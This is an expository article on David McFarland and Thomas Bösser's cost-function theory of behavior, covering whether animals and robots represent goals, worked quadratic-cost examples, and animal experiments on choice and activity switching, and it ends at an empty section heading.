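# Cost-function accounts of behavior and explicit goal representation in animals and robots

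## The question McFarland and Bösser raised

Cost-function accounts of behavior explain what an animal or robot does next by the cost of each option. An activity's cost changes from minute to minute with the animal's condition, and the animal does whatever keeps its total cost lowest. David McFarland, who studied animal behavior at Oxford, developed such an account from the 1970s onward and extended it to robots with Thomas Bösser. They concluded that an animal or machine that trades off its costs well will look as if it is pursuing goals, and that this can happen when nothing inside it represents a goal.

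A small bird feeding on open ground has to eat and drink while watching for hawks. An onlooker who sees it peck at seeds, walk to a puddle, drink, look up and return to the seeds would naturally say that it wanted food and then wanted water. One explanation takes that description literally. Something in the bird's nervous system represents the state of being fed, and the bird compares its present state with that one and acts to reduce the difference. The other explanation involves no such representation. As the bird eats dry seed, the cost of its lack of water rises and further eating becomes less urgent, until drinking takes priority and the bird walks to the puddle. A hawk's shadow changes the priorities again. Both explanations predict the walk to the puddle, so observing it can't show which is correct.

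"To get water" is a good summary of what the bird did, but that doesn't help show that the bird represented the goal. Richer (2021), in *Will AI Create a New Form of Life*, describes a swift that is shot while catching insects in flight. The dead bird's fall has a direction and an end point, and naming the end point describes the fall economically, yet the corpse is not aiming at the ground. For Richer, the end point of the fall exists in the mind of the scientist describing it, whereas the goal of the hunting exists in the swift. The distinction is sound, but he treats the live swift as the easy case, calling it "clearly goal directed", and McFarland disputed cases of that kind. The hunting swift differs from the falling one because it corrects its course, but plenty of devices do that without containing any description of where they will end up.

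### The main texts

McFarland, born in 1938, was a fellow of Balliol College and worked in the Animal Behaviour Research Group of Oxford's zoology department. He had already published a short commentary on the subject, *Intentions as goads* (1983). In the 1980s he also ran a series of seminars at Balliol with two philosophers, Alan Montefiore and Kathy Wilkes, and the physiologist Denis Noble. The seminars led to a debate volume, Montefiore and Noble's *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989). McFarland wrote three of its sixteen chapters, including the last, and took the most radical position in the book. He questioned whether the scientific study of animal behavior needs the concept of either goal-directed or intentional behavior. Montefiore took the opposite extreme, arguing that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without such concepts and that an understanding of human behavior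 must therefore include them.

Scientists and philosophers were on both sides of the dispute. Noble (2022), in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, recalls that he and Montefiore mostly argued against Wilkes and McFarland. As Noble understood him, McFarland thought intentions were feelings that need not influence behavior. Wilkes had a different reason for doubt. She argued that when we ascribe an intention to someone, we do not usually commit ourselves to that particular intention having a physical correlate, so it remains open whether science will find one. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reads McFarland's 1989 writings as denying that even human behavior is genuinely goal-directed. This is much stronger than the claim in the later texts that few systems meet a strict definition.

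McFarland's article "Animals as cost-based robots" followed in 1992. He argued that the mechanisms behind animal behavior are no different in principle from ones an engineer could put in a robot, and that evolution has optimized them with respect to the real costs of the animal's ecological niche. He thought robot designers could work on similar principles.

The fullest statement came a year later in McFarland and Bösser's *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots* (1993). The seventh of its twelve chapters, "Goals and Behavior", comes after the book has covered utility, cost, decision and motivation, so the reader already has an explanation of choice that doesn't use goals. Their term "goal function" is easy to misread. It means the function that an individual's behavior in fact minimizes or maximizes, and the individual need not represent it.

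McFarland and Peter Lanz then wrote *On representation, goals and cognition* (1995), largely to settle the vocabulary. They pointed out that the notion of a goal depends on whether one speaks as the agent, the designer or a naive observer. The designer of a cleaning machine, for example, wants clean floors, and a visitor may say that the machine is hunting for dirt, but the machine itself may contain only a rule for turning when it bumps into a wall.

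In the last of the main texts, *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, published by Oxford University Press in February 2008, McFarland asked what it would take for a robot or an animal to have a mind. The review in Times Higher Education, *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), describes his career as interpreting animals as if they were machines and machines as if they were animals. In the book he also sorted systems into goal-achieving, goal-seeking and goal-directed ones, a classification that a blog post, *Guilty Robots* (2009), quotes from a review by Dov Lerner. McFarland had by now become cautious about real animals. He thought that, given his definitions, the evidence did not yet show whether a dog has explicit beliefs.

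### Planning a goal, or deciding what to do and when

When the argument reached robotics, roboticists were debating goals for separate reasons. In the classical approach, a designer gives the machine a stated goal, such as "all plates in the cupboard", and a model of the world that lists the relevant objects and their locations. A program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that would turn the present situation into the desired one, and the machine carries it out. Such a system clearly represents its goal, because the goal is a line of symbols in memory that the planner reads.

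This kind of planning worked much better in tidy artificial settings than in ordinary rooms. The planner's model must match the world object by object, and it no longer does once someone moves a plate. After each action the planner must also work out which of its stored facts still hold, which researchers call the frame problem. Beer, Chiel and Sterling wrote in *A Biological Perspective on Autonomous Agent Design* that researchers were seeking new designs because classical systems could not cope with unconstrained interaction with the real world. They observed that simple animals already have most of the properties an autonomous agent requires.

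Rodney Brooks of MIT became the best-known advocate of the alternative, called behavior-based robotics. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) divided the robot into activity producers that run in parallel. Each connects sensing directly to action and interacts little with the others. One may steer the robot away from obstacles while another makes it wander. The robot has no central model of the room and no planner to consult one. Brooks reported that robots built this way ran without supervision in standard offices. In a companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he suggested that the classical picture owed much to the architecture of the computers people had been working on, and that biological intelligence is organized quite differently.

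Removing the central planner gives the designer a new problem. Benedict St Johnston, a roboticist at Edinburgh, described it in *Tin men in pinnies* (1995), his Times Higher Education review of the 1993 book. He said the difficulty shifts from how to achieve one high-level goal to what to do, and when, with a large number of simple skills. McFarland and Bösser's example is a household robot that washes and puts away dishes, cleans floors and windows, and has to recharge its battery. While it washes dishes, the floor stays dirty and the battery runs down. A timetable will not solve this, because the right moment to stop washing depends on how many plates remain and how much charge is left. The robot therefore has to keep comparing the costs and benefits of its activities. Ethologists had long studied the same problem in animals that must divide the day between feeding, drinking and courting.

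Like Brooks, McFarland and Bösser thus avoided relying on explicit goals and plans, but they also wanted a common scale on which to compare dishes with battery charge, which a collection of independent activity producers does not supply by itself. The two ideas are hard to reconcile. Behavior-based roboticists hoped that useful abilities would emerge from the interaction of simple parts, and St Johnston asked how a robot could assess the consequences of behavior that arises in that way. The question is fair, because a cost can enter the comparison only if something in the robot, or in its designer's calculations, has attached it to an activity. After the book came out, Rolf Pfeifer listed the candidate theories of intelligence and put McFarland and Bösser under micro-economics, separate from theories based on symbol processing, networks of simple units, or the mathematics of dynamical systems.

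### Motivation, set points, optimality models and representation

Ethologists use "motivation" to mean the condition that makes an animal ready to do one thing rather than another. It depends on the animal's internal state and on what the animal perceives, so a hungry bird beside a heap of seeds is strongly motivated to feed. It is easy to picture motivation as a force inside the animal that pushes it toward food, and psychologists still disagree about whether any such force exists. Murayama and Jach have proposed that motivation may be something people construe from regularities in experience and action. The commentary *Definitional devils and detail* (2025) replies that they overlook the progress made beyond the idea they attack.

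A set point is the level to which a regulating system returns. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the value on the dial, and turns on the heating if the reading is too low. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the error. Okasha similarly says that one way for an animal to produce goal-directed behavior is to compare an inner state that represents the goal with the actual state, and then alter the actual state. He also recounts the philosopher Ernest Nagel's standard example of a goal-directed process, the regulation of the water content of human blood at about 90 percent.

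But a system can hold a steady level without storing that level. Suppose water runs into a tank at a constant rate *a* and leaks out at a rate *kh*, in proportion to the depth *h*. The depth settles at *h* = *a*/*k*, where inflow equals outflow. If someone pours in an extra bucketful, the leak speeds up and the depth returns to *a*/*k*. The tank resists disturbance much as the thermostat does, but no part of it stores the value *a*/*k* or compares the depth with it. An animal whose weight or water content stays constant might work like either one, and we cannot tell which from the constancy alone.

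To build an optimality model, a biologist lists the options open to an animal, chooses a currency for scoring them, adds the constraints (such as how fast a bird can eat or how far away the water is) and calculates which option scores best. She then checks whether real animals choose it. In biology the currency is usually reproductive success or a proxy for it. Wawerla, in a thesis that applied foraging theory to robots deciding when to work and when to refuel, used economic success instead.

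The biologist does the calculation, and the animal may have no access to the quantity it contains. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the day. Okasha explains that they respond mainly to light, while the benefit that natural selection favored is probably something correlated with light, such as escape from predators. A model with predation as its currency could therefore predict the depth of a creature that detects only brightness. Because what a behavior optimizes can differ from what goes on inside the animal, McFarland and Bösser can speak of costs without supposing that the animal knows them.

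The whole dispute depends on the concept of representation, which Lanz and McFarland distinguish from information. Information exists whether or not anything uses it. For example, the rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age even if nobody counts them. A representation also requires a system that accesses the information and uses it. Lanz and McFarland add that representations presuppose design, and McFarland was willing to count natural selection as a designer.

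As the thirsty bird loses water, its blood becomes more concentrated, and that concentration carries information about how much water it lacks. If some part of the brain detects this concentration and triggers drinking, the bird arguably represents its deficit. It does not follow that the bird also represents the goal of having drunk enough. The deficit already exists and affects nerve cells, but the goal state does not exist yet, so something in the bird would have to stand for it and guide behavior toward it. A cost account can include the deficit without including the goal.

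### Intelligence as a matter of outcome

McFarland and Bösser hold that intelligence belongs to the behavior of a system in a particular environment, regardless of the kind of mechanism that produces it. They analyze animals, people and autonomous robots alike as control systems with several tasks to manage. They think we can learn as much about intelligent behavior from a bee that navigates accurately on a cloudy day, or a moth whose simple hearing mechanism serves it well, as from human models. Beer and his colleagues also wanted designers to study animals, but in order to copy the nervous system, whereas McFarland and Bösser wanted the logic of the animals' choices, which an engineer could implement in quite different hardware.

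On this view, the same machine can be intelligent in one place and stupid in another without changing at all. A robot that recharges by driving toward the brightest light does well in a dim basement where the charger carries a lamp, but in a sunny kitchen it drives to the window and stays there all afternoon instead of recharging.

St Johnston accepted the book's starting point but found that its animal examples contributed very little to robotics and that its comparison between evolution and a competitive market for robots was unproductive. These criticisms concern engineering value and do not undermine the claim about explanation. If good outcomes are what make behavior intelligent, then intelligent behavior is no evidence of a plan or a represented goal behind it. Calling behavior "goal-directed" in McFarland's strict sense, however, is a claim about its mechanism and requires evidence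 about that mechanism.

Okasha's account of *Portia*, a genus of hunting spiders, shows that an animal can appear to plan a route while following a rule of thumb. *Portia* reaches its prey by detours during which it loses sight of the prey, and before setting off it appears to scan the terrain, as if choosing a route. Experiments revealed that the spider decides which way to move at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision. In its surroundings, this rule is enough to bring it to the prey by the most direct route.

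## How choice by cost works

*Portia*'s rule of thumb serves one task, getting to the prey. The bird on open ground has several needs, and it can't peck at a seed and drink at the same time. Activities make incompatible demands on the muscles, so an animal carries out one at a time, a bottleneck that McFarland and his colleague Richard Sibly named the behavioral final common path. *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (Tyrrell, 1993) starts from the same assumption and illustrates the resulting problem with a zebra that is short of food and water while a predator lurks nearby. The zebra can graze, head for the water hole, or stand still and hope to escape notice. Hunger, thirst and danger have no natural unit in common, so working out what the zebra should do requires finding one, and McFarland's model uses cost.

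### State space and its lethal boundary

The model describes the bird's condition by its shortage of food, *h* (hunger), and its shortage of water, *w* (thirst). One can measure hunger in this sense, at least roughly. Grafen (2002), in *A state-free optimization model for sequences of behaviour*, suggests using the amount the animal would eat now if it had unlimited food. The two numbers fix a point on a plane, with hunger along one axis and thirst along the other. Body temperature would add a third axis, and fat reserves a fourth. Ethologists call the set of possible points the state space. At its origin, where *h* and *w* are both zero, the bird is short of neither food nor water.

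The bird dies if its state moves far enough from the origin. Wahde (2007), in *Utility and rational decision-making*, represents the limits of survival as a lethal boundary around the state space, and an animal's path typically bends away as it nears this boundary. The limit on one variable can depend on another. For instance, a dehydrated animal may tolerate less heat than a well-watered one.

The bird's choice of activity determines which direction the point moves. If the bird eats at a rate *r*, its hunger falls by *r* every minute and its thirst stays roughly the same. If it drinks at a rate *s*, its thirst falls by *s* every minute and its hunger doesn't change. When it does neither, the point drifts outward as the body uses up food and water. A day's behavior is therefore a path through the space.

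The state-space model does not fit everything an animal does. Grafen points out that it is much harder to say what the underlying state would be for play or sleep than for hunger, and he built a model without states partly to avoid putting such activities at a disadvantage. This limitation does not affect accounts of eating and drinking, where the deficits are real bodily quantities.

The last component is a cost for each point in the space. McFarland (1977), in *Decision making in animals*, based this cost on natural selection. An animal has to decide when to feed, court and sleep in a way that gives it the best chance of surviving and reproducing, and cost is whatever reduces that chance. Houston and McNamara later measured it as a loss of future reproductive success. In their framework, an action may contribute to reproduction directly, as mating does, or only by changing the animal's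 state, as when a meal leaves a bird in better condition to produce offspring.

### Why the deficits are squared

In *On the fitness of behavior sequences* (1976), Sibly and McFarland scored an animal's condition with a quadratic cost, which in the simplest case is

*C* = *h*² + *w*².

Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, use the same formula and justify it biologically, on the grounds that reducing a large deficit should count for more than reducing a small one by the same amount. Under the formula, reducing hunger from 6 to 5 lowers the cost by 11 (from 36 to 25), while reducing it from 2 to 1 lowers the cost by only 3. The lethal boundary makes this plausible, since a seed does more for a bird near starvation than for one that is nearly full.

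There is also a mathematical reason to expect squared terms. Cost is lowest at the origin, so if it varies smoothly, its slope there is zero. The first term that makes a difference close to the origin is therefore a squared one, whatever the true function looks like further out. The assumption that cost is squared is much weaker near the edge of the space. The formula assigns a large cost to a bird at the lethal boundary and only a slightly larger one to a bird that has just crossed it, even though crossing it is fatal.

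Adding the two squares is a separate assumption. Suppose hunger brings a small risk *p* of dying today and thirst a small, independent risk *q*. The chance of surviving both is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), or 1 − *p* − *q* + *pq*. Since *pq* is negligible when both risks are small, the total risk is about *p* + *q*. If thirst makes hunger more dangerous, the risks don't simply add, and the formula needs another term containing *hw*. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such interactions, as earlier modelers had.

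By Pythagoras, the cost *h*² + *w*² is the square of the distance from the bird's present state to the origin, so the cost falls exactly when the state moves closer to the origin. Because the origin looks like a target on the biologist's graph, it is easy to assume that the bird has it as a target too.

### Eating or drinking: a worked example

Over a very short time *dt*, eating reduces hunger from *h* to *h* − *r dt*, so *h*² falls by 2*hr dt*, ignoring a negligible term in *dt*². Eating therefore lowers the cost at the rate 2*hr*, and drinking similarly lowers it at the rate 2*ws*. Since both rates include the factor 2, the bird lowers its cost fastest by eating if *hr* is larger than *ws* and drinking if it is smaller.

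Suppose a bird with *h* = 6 and *w* = 5 can eat or drink one unit a minute. Eating lowers its cost by 2 × 6 × 1 = 12 a minute and drinking by 2 × 5 × 1 = 10, so it should eat. If it then finds a deeper puddle where it can drink 1.5 units a minute, drinking lowers its cost by 2 × 5 × 1.5 = 15 a minute while eating still lowers it by 12, so it should drink. The bird is no thirstier than before, and it's still hungrier than it is thirsty. Its choice changes because it can drink faster.

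At the deeper puddle the bird drinks for 40 seconds, by which time its thirst has fallen to 4 and both products equal 6. If it went on drinking, food would become the better option, and after a few pecks water would be better again. The bird therefore moves along the line on which *hr* = *ws*, dividing its time between eating and drinking. To stay on the line it must spend 9 minutes in every 13 eating, because it takes in seeds more slowly than water, even though water's faster rate made it drink first. When the rates are equal, it spends equal time on each, as Marshall and colleagues also find.

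Like motivation, the product *hr* depends on both the bird's condition and its surroundings. Wahde plots thirst against the availability of water and draws a curve, which he calls a motivational isocline, through all the points where the tendency to drink is equally strong. A mildly thirsty animal with plenty of water can therefore have as strong a tendency to drink as a very thirsty one with little water. Under the product rule, for example, a thirst of 5 with water at 1.5 units a minute lies on the same isocline as a thirst of 7.5 with water at 1 unit a minute.

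The method also works for activities that affect several needs at once. Juicy berries might lower hunger and thirst by 0.6 each per minute. Their total would be 2 × 6 × 0.6 + 2 × 5 × 0.6 = 13.2, which is higher than 12 for the seeds and 10 for the shallow puddle, even though the berries reduce hunger more slowly than the seeds and thirst more slowly than the puddle. Many foods contain water, and Marshall and colleagues suggest this may help explain why animals deprived of both food and water often feed before they drink.

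An activity can also have a cost of its own, apart from the state it leads to. The model measures this cost in the same units as the cost of hunger or thirst. Suppose the seeds lie in the open, where the risk from hawks adds 4 units of cost a minute, and the shallow puddle lies under a bush. The net gain from eating falls from 12 to 8, so drinking, at 10, is now the better choice.

This behavior depends on squaring the deficits. If the cost were *h* + *w*, eating would lower it at the rate *r* and drinking at the rate *s*, whatever the size of the deficits. At the deeper puddle, the bird would drink for three minutes and twenty seconds, until its thirst was gone, and only then turn to the seeds. It would do the same with a hunger of 60. A linear cost makes the animal satisfy one need fully before it starts on the other, and when the two rates are equal, it gives no reason to start with one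 need rather than the other.

### When the next moment is enough

The rule depends only on how fast the cost is falling now. Such a rule can easily do badly over a longer period, just as a chess player who always takes the most valuable piece on offer soon loses. For this bird, however, no other rule could do better, and the proof is short.

Suppose *t* minutes have passed and the bird has spent *a* of them eating and the rest drinking. Its cost now depends only on how it divided the time, not on the order. Plotted against *a*, the cost is a U-shaped curve, because it is the sum of two squares. At the bottom of the U, moving an instant from one activity to the other gains nothing, which means that *hr* = *ws*. Early on, the bird may not have had time to reach that point, and the best it could have done is to give every minute to the activity with the larger product, as the rule makes it do.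 Once the products match, the rule keeps them matched, so the bird stays at the bottom of the U. Its cost at every minute is therefore as low as any division of the time could have made it, and so its total cost over the whole period is also the lowest possible.

The result also covers interruptions. Marshall and colleagues assume that the animal's meal may be interrupted at any time and that its condition at that point decides its score. An animal that always keeps its cost as low as possible gets the best score it could have had at that point, whenever the interruption comes. They draw on a 2011 proof by Alasdair Houston and others, which covers foods that each contain the same two nutrients.

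But the argument requires that switching between activities adds no cost, that the cost rises more and more steeply as each deficit grows, and that the rates *r* and *s* stay constant. The deficits may grow steadily in the meantime, as long as eating reduces hunger faster than it grows and drinking does the same for thirst. Suppose, for example, that the shallow puddle will dry up after four minutes and the cost is measured after eight. A bird that follows the rule eats for one minute, divides the next three equally between eating and drinking, and has a thirst of 3.5 when the water disappears. It can still eliminate its hunger in the remaining time, but its thirst leaves it with a cost of 12.25. If it instead drank for three and a half of the first four minutes and ate for the other four and a half of the eight, both deficits would end at 1.5, for a cost of only 4.5.

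For cases like this one, Houston and McNamara use dynamic programming, which works backward from the end of the period. The biologist first scores each possible final state by the reproductive success that should follow from it. She then finds the best action for every state the animal might be in one step before the end, then two steps before, and so on back to the present. This gives a table of the best action for each state and time. Selection might approximate the table by giving an animal a habit of drinking early on hot days, but simply comparing *hr* with *ws* would not be enough to produce that behavior.

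### The cost of changing activity

Once the two products are equal, the simple rule makes the bird switch to water after each peck and back to seeds after each sip. If the seeds were ten meters from the puddle, the bird would do little but walk. Ethologists call this constant switching dithering. Changing activity has a cost, often just the travel time, during which neither deficit falls. Grafen gives the example of an animal that has to push open a heavy door to reach its food. To eat for half an hour, it has to push the door once if it eats in a single session and three times if it eats in ten-minute bouts.

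The obvious remedy is to add a margin, so that the bird at the shallow puddle continues what it is doing until the alternative would lower its cost faster by more than 4 units a minute. Starting from *h* = 6 and *w* = 5, it eats for three minutes, until its hunger is 3 and drinking would lower its cost by 10 units a minute, compared with 6 for eating. It then drinks for four minutes, eats for three more and drinks for a final minute. The bird makes three walks in all, whereas without a margin it would have to walk back and forth endlessly.

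The margin needed to justify a walk depends on how long the bird will stay once it arrives, because the walk is a single loss, whereas 2*hr* and 2*ws* are rates. With equal rates, *t* minutes of drinking lower the cost by 2*t*(*w* − *h*) more than *t* minutes of eating would. A gap of 2 between the deficits is therefore worth 16 units over a four-minute stay but only 2 over half a minute. The cost of changing makes the decision depend on the future, which it did not before, and the proof no longer applies.

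Marshall and colleagues looked for a mechanism that would keep deficits low despite travel time and interruptions. In their simulation, an animal moves between food and water and always heads for whichever it is more motivated to get, but motivation no longer simply equals the deficit. They started from a 1985 model by Houston and Brian Sumida, in which an activity gets a boost while it is reducing its deficit and the boost fades with time. They added cross-inhibition, in which each motivation suppresses the other in proportion to its own strength. They then varied the travel time and the chance of interruption, each over a tenfold range, and searched for the settings that left the animal with the lowest *h*² + *w*².

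In every case, the best settings included cross-inhibition stronger than the rate at which motivation decayed. The resulting instability is useful because it turns a slight lead for hunger into a large one, so the animal keeps eating instead of switching as soon as drinking offers a slight advantage. The settings needed little fine tuning. Performance stayed within 3 percent of the best found throughout the favorable range, while the gap between the best and worst settings averaged over 12 percent. These figures compare only versions of one mechanism. Marshall and colleagues left open what the best conceivable strategy would be, so when switching is costly, we know that a simple mechanism does well but not how close it comes to the optimum.

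### Real cost, goal function and utility

So far the bird has minimized exactly the cost that its environment imposes, but real animals may not. McFarland therefore distinguishes the real cost function from the goal function. The real cost function describes how each state and activity affects the animal's survival and reproduction, and it depends on the world. If a hawk moves into the area, the real cost of feeding in the open rises immediately, even if no bird has noticed. The goal function is what the individual's behavior minimizes, and it depends on how that individual is built.

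A bird might give thirst only half its proper weight and act so as to minimize *h*² + *w*²/2. At the deeper puddle, eating would lower that quantity by 12 a minute and drinking by only 7.5, so the bird would eat. Its choice would be consistent but wrong, because drinking would have lowered its real cost faster. Wahde makes a similar distinction when he calls an agent rational if it maximizes its utility, but adds that its behavior will be intelligent only if evolution or learning has shaped the utility appropriately.

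Natural selection tends to make the two functions more alike, because birds that undervalue water leave fewer descendants. This happens slowly, and the result suits the conditions in which the birds' ancestors lived. Grafen observes that an animal in an artificial environment may still be optimizing a quantity, but one that bears little resemblance to Darwinian fitness. On a farm, where the farmer decides which animals breed, an animal's choices may have almost no effect on its fitness.

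Utility in economics is also different. In the textbook model that Grafen describes, a consumer buys amounts *x* and *y* of two goods at prices *p* and *q*, cannot spend more than a budget *b*, and chooses the affordable combination with the highest utility *u*(*x*, *y*). Economists place almost no restrictions on *u*, hoping that some choice of it will fit any reasonable behavior, whereas biologists' optimality models usually fix the currency beforehand. A goal function describes what an individual's choices actually optimize, so it is closer to the economist's utility than the real cost function is.

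John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to define utility more exactly. Wahde's example is a person who is indifferent between a certain $30 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of $100 at 1, the utility of $30 must be 0.5. Other gambles give the utilities of other amounts. The method works only if the person's preferences meet certain conditions, such as being complete and transitive. Transitive means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk. Even then, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

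A person's preferences define this utility, so it has no correct shape, whereas the bird's real cost does have one, and the bird can get it wrong. Treating the squared cost as a utility with the sign reversed also implies that the bird should avoid gambles, which economists call risk aversion. This has nothing to do with choosing between seeds and water. For example, the bird should prefer a certain hunger of 3, which costs 9, to an even chance of 0 or 6, which costs 18 on average.

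### Choosing without a target

"Quasi-utility" is a handy word for the products *hr* and *ws*, which serve as utilities in the bird's choice. There is no good evidence that the term is McFarland and Bösser's own. The chapter titles of their 1993 book include "Utility", "State and Cost" and "The Goal Function in Robot Architecture", and when Wahde summarizes their work on robots, which also used quadratic costs, he writes simply of utility or cost. The prefix is still useful because it limits the claim. To attribute a quasi-utility to an animal is to claim that its options fall on a single scale at any given moment and that it takes the highest one. This leaves open whether the animal enjoys anything, whether it would choose consistently among gambles, and whether any part of its brain stores the number.

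The Times Higher Education review describes each of the book's agents as having an internal value system for assessing costs and benefits. It also says the book explains how to combine separate utility functions into one large goal function. An engineer could build a robot with such a system, but an organism can manage with much less, as Wahde shows with *Stentor*, which has only one cell and therefore no nervous system.

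*Stentor* feeds by sweeping food into its mouth. When something noxious drifts in, it can turn away, reverse the beating hairs that draw in the water, contract and wait, or let go of its rock and leave. These responses demand more and more energy in that order, and *Stentor* usually tries the cheap ones first, though it sometimes skips a step. Wahde reproduces the pattern with a model from John Staddon, in which each response has a level *U* that the irritant *X* pushes up and that leaks away over time:

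d*U*/d*t* = *bX* − *aU*.

The constants *a* and *b* differ from one response to another, while feeding has a fixed level. At each moment the cell performs whichever behavior has the highest level. In Wahde's simulation the irritant fades slowly, so after the first round the cell stops trying the milder responses and detaches at once. This happens only because the levels have not yet decayed, though it looks as if the cell has learned that the milder responses are useless. Wahde calls the levels utilities, but they are a clear case of quasi-utility, since nobody supposes that the cell values anything.

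The bird's rule is hardly more demanding. Something in the bird must respond to each deficit and to how fast the food or water is coming in, combine the two, and let the stronger result control the muscles. Like the leaking tank, the bird needs no stored target level. It needs only a signal that weakens as it drinks and stops at a certain point. The biologist defines the deficits *h* and *w* as distances from a preferred state, the origin, but the bird does not have to store that state. Tyrrell says that mechanisms like this involve no explicit plans but are "to some extent goal-driven", because the behavior they produce tends to correct disturbances in the body.

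When the shallow puddle is right beside the seeds and switching between them takes almost no effort, the bird eats for a minute and then divides its time equally between eating and drinking until it needs neither food nor water. Minimizing *h*² + *w*² over the whole period would give the same sequence, but the bird produces it by repeatedly comparing two products. It never squares a deficit or adds up a total cost, and it doesn't need a stored description of being fed and watered to guide it.

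## What animal experiments show and what a fitted cost function leaves open

The bird in the worked example obeys the cost rule because its behavior is the result of a calculation. Real animals may not obey it, and McFarland proposed testing this by comparing their actual behavior with the theoretical optimum. Cost models have predicted fairly well which option an animal settles on and how it reschedules its activities when the cost of one rises. They have had more trouble explaining what makes an animal stop one activity and start another.

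### Doves and pigeons working for food

The product rule predicts that if we plot a bird's hunger against its thirst, the states in which food and water attract it equally will lie on a straight line through the origin. Doubling the rate at which food arrives halves the hunger needed to balance a given thirst, so the line should rotate about the origin. If the bird instead added its hunger to the rate of eating, the line would shift sideways and keep its slope. Sibly, who worked out the quadratic cost with McFarland, studied how these two factors combine in Barbary doves and concluded in *How incentive and deficit determine feeding tendency* (1975) that they multiply. This supports the squared cost only indirectly, because several other cost functions also make the line rotate.

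Pigeons choosing between two sources of the same food provide a simpler test. *Optimality Analyses of Operant Behavior and Their Relation to Optimal Foraging* (Staddon, 1980) reviews experiments in which a hungry pigeon faces two keys. Each key has its own fixed chance of giving brief access to food when pecked. Suppose the chance is 1 in 20 on the left and 1 in 40 on the right. Once the pigeon has sampled both keys, it gains nothing by pecking the right one again, so it should peck only the left. Pigeons usually do end up choosing the better key exclusively, and so do titmice.

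An older series of experiments seemed to show the opposite. On each trial the experimenter put a reward on one of two sides, with probability *p* on the better side and 1 − *p* on the other. Rats reportedly chose the better side every time. Fish, and by some accounts pigeons, reportedly matched the probabilities, choosing the better side on 75 percent of trials when *p* was 0.75. Matching is a poor strategy if the trials are independent, because the animal gets the reward on only 62.5 percent of trials (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 75 percent if it always chooses the better side.

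Staddon thought the most likely explanation was a detail of the procedure. To make animals sample both sides, experimenters often left an unclaimed reward in place until the animal collected it. An animal that tries the better side and finds nothing can then be sure that the food is on the other side, so its best strategy is to try the better side first and switch after a failure. To collect 100 rewards, it makes 100 choices of the better side, 75 of which succeed, and then 25 choices of the other. The better side therefore gets 80 percent of the choices, and in general a share of 1/(2 − *p*). An animal that does this perfectly looks very much like one that is matching at 75 percent. Anyone scoring an animal against an optimum therefore needs to get the rules of its environment right, although Staddon thought that settling the question would take further experiments.

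### Mink and heavy doors

Changing activity also has a cost, and the earlier calculations suggested that this cost should make an animal change less often and stay longer at each activity. Cooper and Mason (2000) examined this in American mink. According to Grafen, they based their arena on commercial fur farming but added activity areas at the ends of wire corridors. The mink entered each area through a door, and the experimenters varied the weight the animal had to push. The effort of entering was the same however long the mink then stayed.

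Grafen calculated how an ideal mink would respond if it divided its time between feeding, drinking and resting. When both doors get heavier, every bout gets longer. When only the drinking door gets heavier, a mink that must feed, drink and rest in that order lengthens its meals as much as its drinks, because it has to push the heavy door once per cycle and can save effort only by lengthening the whole cycle. Given more freedom, it drinks less often and for longer. With 12 bouts to divide between food and water, it starts with six of each and gives up drinking bouts as the door gets heavier.

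According to Grafen, the data confirm what Cooper and Mason had expected about door weights, and his calculations make some of those expectations exact. The agreement is only about the direction of the effects. Grafen chose the model's numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from the animals, so the quantitative test remained to be done.

### Courtship in sticklebacks and newts

A male three-spined stickleback in the breeding season alternates between courting females and tending his nest. McFarland thought that animals often alternate by time-sharing, in which one activity is dominant and controls when the other occurs and how long it lasts. He and Cohen argued in 1979 that time-sharing controls stickleback courtship. The alternative is competition, in which the fish switches when its motivation for the other activity exceeds its motivation for the current one. The bird that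 repeatedly compares *hr* with *ws* is an example of competition.

Experimenters can try to separate the two by interrupting the animal. Under time-sharing, the subordinate activity has a limited period, which continues to elapse while the animal is held up. A fish delayed long enough on its way to the subordinate activity should therefore turn back to the dominant one, whereas a fish delayed on its way to the dominant activity should carry on when released.

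Crawford and Colgan (1989), in *Motivational Models of Courtship in Male Threespine Sticklebacks (Gasterosteus Aculeatus)*, judged that earlier work had theoretical and methodological faults, and they ran a modified version with two interruptions. They tested 18 males, each of which could see either one or three females and had a nest with or without eggs. They judged which activity was dominant from incomplete visits and from how much the length of visits varied. They found little support for competition. In 33 of 36 sessions, the evidence for time-sharing was absent or contradictory, and they accepted a third model in which the fish switches at random. They suspected that the other three sessions were artifacts of how they assessed dominance.

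Crawford and Colgan accepted the random model by default when the tests failed to support its rival, so their result is weaker than a demonstration that sticklebacks switch at random. It is still a problem for McFarland, whose favored mechanism failed in an animal he had used to argue for it. It is also a problem for the simplest mechanical reading of the cost model, in which the stronger of two continuously compared tendencies takes over.

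Male smooth newts court under water but have to surface to breathe, and a male that leaves may lose the female. In *Towards a model of the courtship of the smooth newt Triturus vulgaris*, Houston, Halliday and McFarland (1977) paid special attention to observability, the engineering term for whether a system's internal state can be worked out from its inputs and outputs. If a male's behavior depended only on his sperm supply minus his need for oxygen, a male high on both would act exactly like a male low on both, and an observer could not tell them apart by watching.

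A simulation called NEWTSEX represents the transition between two stages of newt courtship. In the first, Retreat Display, the male displays to the female while backing away. In the second, Creep, he turns and moves off ahead of her. Normally she follows and touches his tail, and he then deposits a packet of sperm, or spermatophore. The simulation combines four influences on the male: the female's behavior, his remaining supply of spermatophores, his need for oxygen, and feedback from his own actions. If the female does not touch his tail when she should, the model predicts that he will wait for a time proportional to his supply and then go back to displaying. *How Long Will Newts Wait?* reports experiments that controlled the female's behavior and supported the prediction. The waits varied a great deal, however, and the effect of breathing on courtship needed more work.

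NEWTSEX is a causal model, and it isn't clear that a cost function alone would have predicted the same thing. A male with plenty of spermatophores has more to gain from this female, which favors waiting, but he also loses less by starting over, which favors giving up early. Without measured costs, we can't tell which consideration should weigh more, and a cost account could fit either result.

### Working back from behavior to a cost

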